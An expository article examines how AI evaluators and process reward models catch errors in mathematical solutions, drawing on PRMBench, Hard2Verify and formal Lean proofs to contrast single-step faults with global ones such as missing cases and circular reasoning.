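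Sometimes a solver checks special cases and treats the result as general. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a solver who checked only those values could do all forty calculations correctly and still wrongly conclude that the formula always gives a prime. For n = 40, it gives 1,681, which is 41².

Finally, a solution can answer the wrong question. If a problem asks for the perimeter of a 3 by 4 rectangle and the solution multiplies the sides to get 12, the multiplication is right but 12 is the area. The evaluator has to compare the last line with the problem to see the mistake.

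### Errors planted in correct solutions

*PRMBench* is the main source of scores for separate types of error. It starts from fully correct solutions in PRM800K, which GPT-4o rewrote to include a specified type of error, using a different prompt for each type. Outputs with the wrong structure were discarded. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or similar qualifications then checked a tenth of the benchmark and found the changes reasonable in over 92% of cases. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels, including about 750 problems for each of eight types of error and 165 with alternative correct solutions. An average solution has 13 steps, two of them flawed.

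The table compares plain false statements with three error types that seem more global. For each evaluator, it lists the detection rate on flawed steps, then the false alarm rate on sound steps in the same solutions.

| Planted error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 55% / 11% | 56% / 10% | 51% / 7% |
| Missing condition | 35% / 11% | 28% / 10% | 24% / 6% |
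| Contradiction between steps | 74% / 16% | 69% / 12% | 55% / 8% |
| Circular logic | 66% / 35% | 44% / 17% | 23% / 6% |

The result for missing conditions is the clearest. All three evaluators had detection rates 21 to 28 percentage points lower for missing conditions than for false statements, but almost the same false alarm rates. A change in strictness would have moved both rates, so these evaluators seem to be worse at noticing missing conditions.

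People may not have the same difficulty with missing conditions. On the benchmark's summary score, which averages the F1 scores for sound and flawed steps, human volunteers scored 84.8 on false statements and 81.6 on missing conditions. GPT-4o's score fell from 72.0 to 62.5, and the Qwen model's from 73.7 to 60.3. Each human score comes from one volunteer judging 50 solutions, so a difference of three points in either direction could be due to chance.

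The designers also made a version with problems from biology, chemistry and physics. Missing conditions were again harder for the Qwen model than false statements, but only by four to seven points. The solutions in this version are about half as long, which may have made missing conditions easier to notice.

### What the planted errors leave out

The high detection rates for contradictions don't show that evaluators are good at connecting distant steps. In *PRMBench*'s example, the problem includes the equation x² − x − 1 = 0. Step 5 correctly replaces x² with x + 1, but step 8 replaces it with x − 1. These steps contradict each other, but an evaluator can find the mistake by comparing step 8 with the problem, without reading step 5.

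The scores for circular logic are even harder to interpret. The benchmark treats circularity as a form of redundancy, in which the reasoning leaves a step A, returns to it and then continues. Returning to A is redundant but harmless if the solution has already established it, whereas a truly circular argument never establishes A. An evaluator that accepts a harmless loop is judging the mathematics correctly, but the benchmark may still count this as a missed error.

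The printed example is closer to real circularity. The solution assumes that an expression equals 2, substitutes into it, simplifies and concludes that the assumption was right. But the same algebra shows, without the assumption, that the expression equals 2, so deleting a few words would fix the argument.

Another example involves true steps that don't help. The solution needs the product of two squared sines but uses the formula for adding sines. The benchmark labels eight steps in a row as errors, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking accepted five of them. Three of the five are true: the formula itself, a correct simplification, and the remark that this doesn't help with the product. Whether Gemini was wrong to accept these three depends on whether an evaluator should judge each step's truth or its contribution to the goal. Gemini also accepted a plainly false step that gave the sine of 45° as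 1.

Even the missing conditions can be visible in a single step. One solution replaces (√(x − 3))² = 5 with |x − 3| = 5 and gets the answers 8 and −2. Among real numbers, −2 is impossible because it would require the square root of −5. An evaluator who knows when a square root exists can reject this false step without reading the rest of the solution.

When GPT-4o introduced errors into solutions for *PRMBench*, it had to list at least one flawed step for each error, so the benchmark can't include a fault that belongs to no written step. *PRMBench* shows that evaluators tend to miss the step where a condition should have appeared, but it can't show how often they miss a case that the solution never mentions.

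### Errors that models make unprompted

Pandit and colleagues describe two natural errors from Hard2Verify that Seed-OSS-36B accepted.

In the first case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a problem from the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. It showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point, then matched their coefficients as if the polynomials were equal everywhere. But x² and 2x, for example, are equal at x = 2 and have different coefficients. The human annotators objected to the step for this reason, but Seed-OSS-36B didn't mention it.

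In the second, from the 2024 shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 took a number α that isn't an even integer, wrote it as a whole number m plus a fraction β, and continued with m odd and β at least 2/3. The annotators pointed out that this ignores the case where m is even and β is between 0 and 1/3, as when α is 2.1. They also objected that the solution used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which concerns how evenly the fractional parts of a number's multiples spread out, without specifying the estimate it needed or its choice of n.

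The annotators found a missing case and an overgeneralised special case while labelling one step at a time, although both are on the list of global errors. They could see the whole solution, and because every step had to be properly justified, they could mark a step as wrong for something the solution left out. Seed-OSS-36B was also given the whole solution when it accepted both faulty steps, so lack of context doesn't explain its mistakes.

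Guo and colleagues sorted the flaws in model-written solutions into five types. Calculation errors and mistakes in handling inequalities usually occur in a particular line. "Solution by guess" (drawing conclusions from examples or patterns without a general argument) and circular reasoning (assuming what should be proved) concern how lines relate to each other. The last type, logical fallacies, covers everything else and could include errors of either kind.

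In this study, the models gave the right answer to 117 of the 146 problems with checkable answers, but the annotators judged the reasoning sound in only 58 of those 117 solutions. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 of 31 answers right, but none of the reasoning was sound. Guessing a pattern from small cases would often produce a right answer with unsound reasoning, although a gap in an otherwise good argument would too.

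Most models tested on DeltaBench detected strategy errors less often than calculation errors. A strategy error is at least partly a fault in how the steps serve the goal, so this result is consistent with the scores for missing conditions.

### Proofs of the wrong formal statement

Some mathematicians write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. Unless the program has a bug, it judges each step correctly. But correct steps aren't enough, because the program checks the proof only against the statement that somebody typed, which may not be the one they meant.

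Suppose a theorem should cover all numbers between 2 and 5, but the person formalising it accidentally types "greater than 5 and less than 2". No number meets both conditions, so any conclusion about such numbers is vacuously true, and the proof checker will accept a short proof of it, however absurd.

Reversing the order of two phrases can cause a similar error. "For every number there is a larger one" is true and easy to prove, but "There is a number larger than every number" is false. Someone trying to state a difficult claim of the second form might write the first form by mistake and prove that easier statement instead.

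Lean's conventions can also turn a familiar formula into a different claim. Its ordinary subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0, and its division by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient for the software and harmless to anyone who remembers them.

In all these cases, the evaluator catches every wrong step and raises no false alarms, but the verdict derived from its step judgments can still be wrong about the original problem. Only comparing the formal statement with the intended one can reveal the mistake. That comparison is usually much shorter than the proof, which is an advantage of formal checking, but it requires a person or model that understands the original problem.

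### Turning global errors into local ones

Many of these errors are hard to find only because the solution leaves something out. If the writer has to state the missing part, an evaluator can check it like any other step. Barkallah and colleagues argue this for their modular format, which they say turns one global verification problem into many local ones.

Their rule for using a module is particularly helpful for finding missing cases. Before a proof can use another module's conclusion, it has to show that the module's premises hold. In the proof about n² + n + 1, one module would have the premise n = 3k and the other n = 3k + 2. The final module concerns every whole number, so it would have to show that every whole number satisfies one of these premises. The evaluator could then reject that specific claim, since n = 1 is a counterexample.

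The format also forbids cycles. If an arrow leads from each module to every module it uses, no path of arrows may return to its starting point. A simple program can check this however long the proof is, and it would reject the two lemmas about n and n + 1 immediately. A second set of links records which assumptions each module inherits. Each module can inherit from only one parent, which keeps it from picking up conflicting assumptions from two parts of the proof.

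The same idea extends to the other faults:

| Fault | What the solution has to state | What the evaluator can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing case | That the listed cases are all of them | Whether anything falls outside them |
| Circular argument | Which results each proof uses | Whether the links form a loop |
| Assumption used outside its scope | The conditions attached to each result | Whether they hold wherever the result is used |
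| Symbol that changes meaning | A definition and where it applies | Whether each use fits the definition |
| Special case taken as general | Exactly what the proof establishes | Whether the stated result is any broader |
| Wrong question answered | The goal, next to the final conclusion | Whether the two match |

This is a strong reply to the claim that step-by-step checking can't find global errors. It also fits the *Theoria* results, in which judges of rewritten steps found more hidden premises than judges of the whole solution. Evidently, evaluators can see the whole solution and still not notice what is missing from it.

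### What remains after the rewriting

An evaluator can check a missing step once it is written down, but can still misjudge it. The line in Claude Sonnet 4's solution already stated which values of α it covered, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted it.

The format doesn't guarantee small steps, either. Barkallah and colleagues point out that a single module could contain an entire complicated proof. The rewriting model could also add the missing case without mentioning it, or overlook an assumption that the original solution used. Comparing the two versions guards against these errors, but it requires judging the whole solution.

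A solution can be circular because of a result that it cites but does not prove. Students often use L'Hôpital's rule to show that sin x / x approaches 1 as x approaches 0. This requires the derivative of sin x, and the usual proof of that derivative relies on the same limit. The circularity is not visible in the written solution, because the proof of the derivative is in a textbook. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the solution may assume.

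Splitting a solution into modules can also hide a contradiction between them. Suppose one module concludes that p is odd and another, which doesn't use the first, concludes that p = 2. An evaluator that judges each module perfectly will find the false conclusion or the bad assumption behind it. A real evaluator might find both arguments convincing and accept them. It would then notice the error only if it compared the two conclusions, which can't both be true.

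Some solutions, including some in PRM800K, contain no false or unjustified step but never answer the problem. To catch these, an evaluator has to compare the last line with what the problem asked for.

### Cheap checks on the whole solution

Some checks on a finished solution take a few seconds, whatever its length. A distance can't be negative, and a probability can't exceed 1. A claim about all whole numbers must hold for 1 and 2. If a problem treats two quantities identically, an answer that treats them differently is suspicious. Comparing signs refuted the cosine solution, and trying n = 1 refuted this one.

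These checks detect an error by its consequences, so they can catch both a slip in one line and a missing case, but they rarely locate the error. They also depend on a result that could look wrong, so a flawed proof of a true theorem passes all of them, as does a solution that reaches the right answer by a bad argument.

A hypothetical example shows what such a check could add. The step checker described earlier rejects 85% of flawed ten-step solutions and 26% of sound ones. If a fifth of flawed solutions have only a fault that doesn't appear in any written step, the checker will reject just 26% of those, because each of their steps looks sound and it rejects them only by false alarm. Its overall detection rate then falls to 73%. Even if it caught every flaw that appears in a step, it would detect only about 85% of flawed solutions.

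If a quick look at the whole solution catches half of the global errors that the step checker missed, detection rises from 73% to 80%. If the quick look also rejects 1% of sound solutions, the false alarm rate rises from 26% to about 27%. The added detection is worth the extra false alarms, and detection would rise further if the quick look also caught some ordinary slips.

The one-fifth figure is a guess, because none of the benchmarks and experiments described so far measures what share of flawed solutions contain only global errors, or how often a step-by-step check misses them. *PRMBench* and Hard2Verify assign every error to a step, and *Theoria*'s step judges worked from solutions that had been rewritten to expose hidden premises.

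To measure the miss rate, experts would have to decide whether each flawed solution contains a written step that is at fault, and they might well disagree. In the proof about n² + n + 1, one expert could blame line 3, while another could say that all three lines are fine and a fourth is missing.
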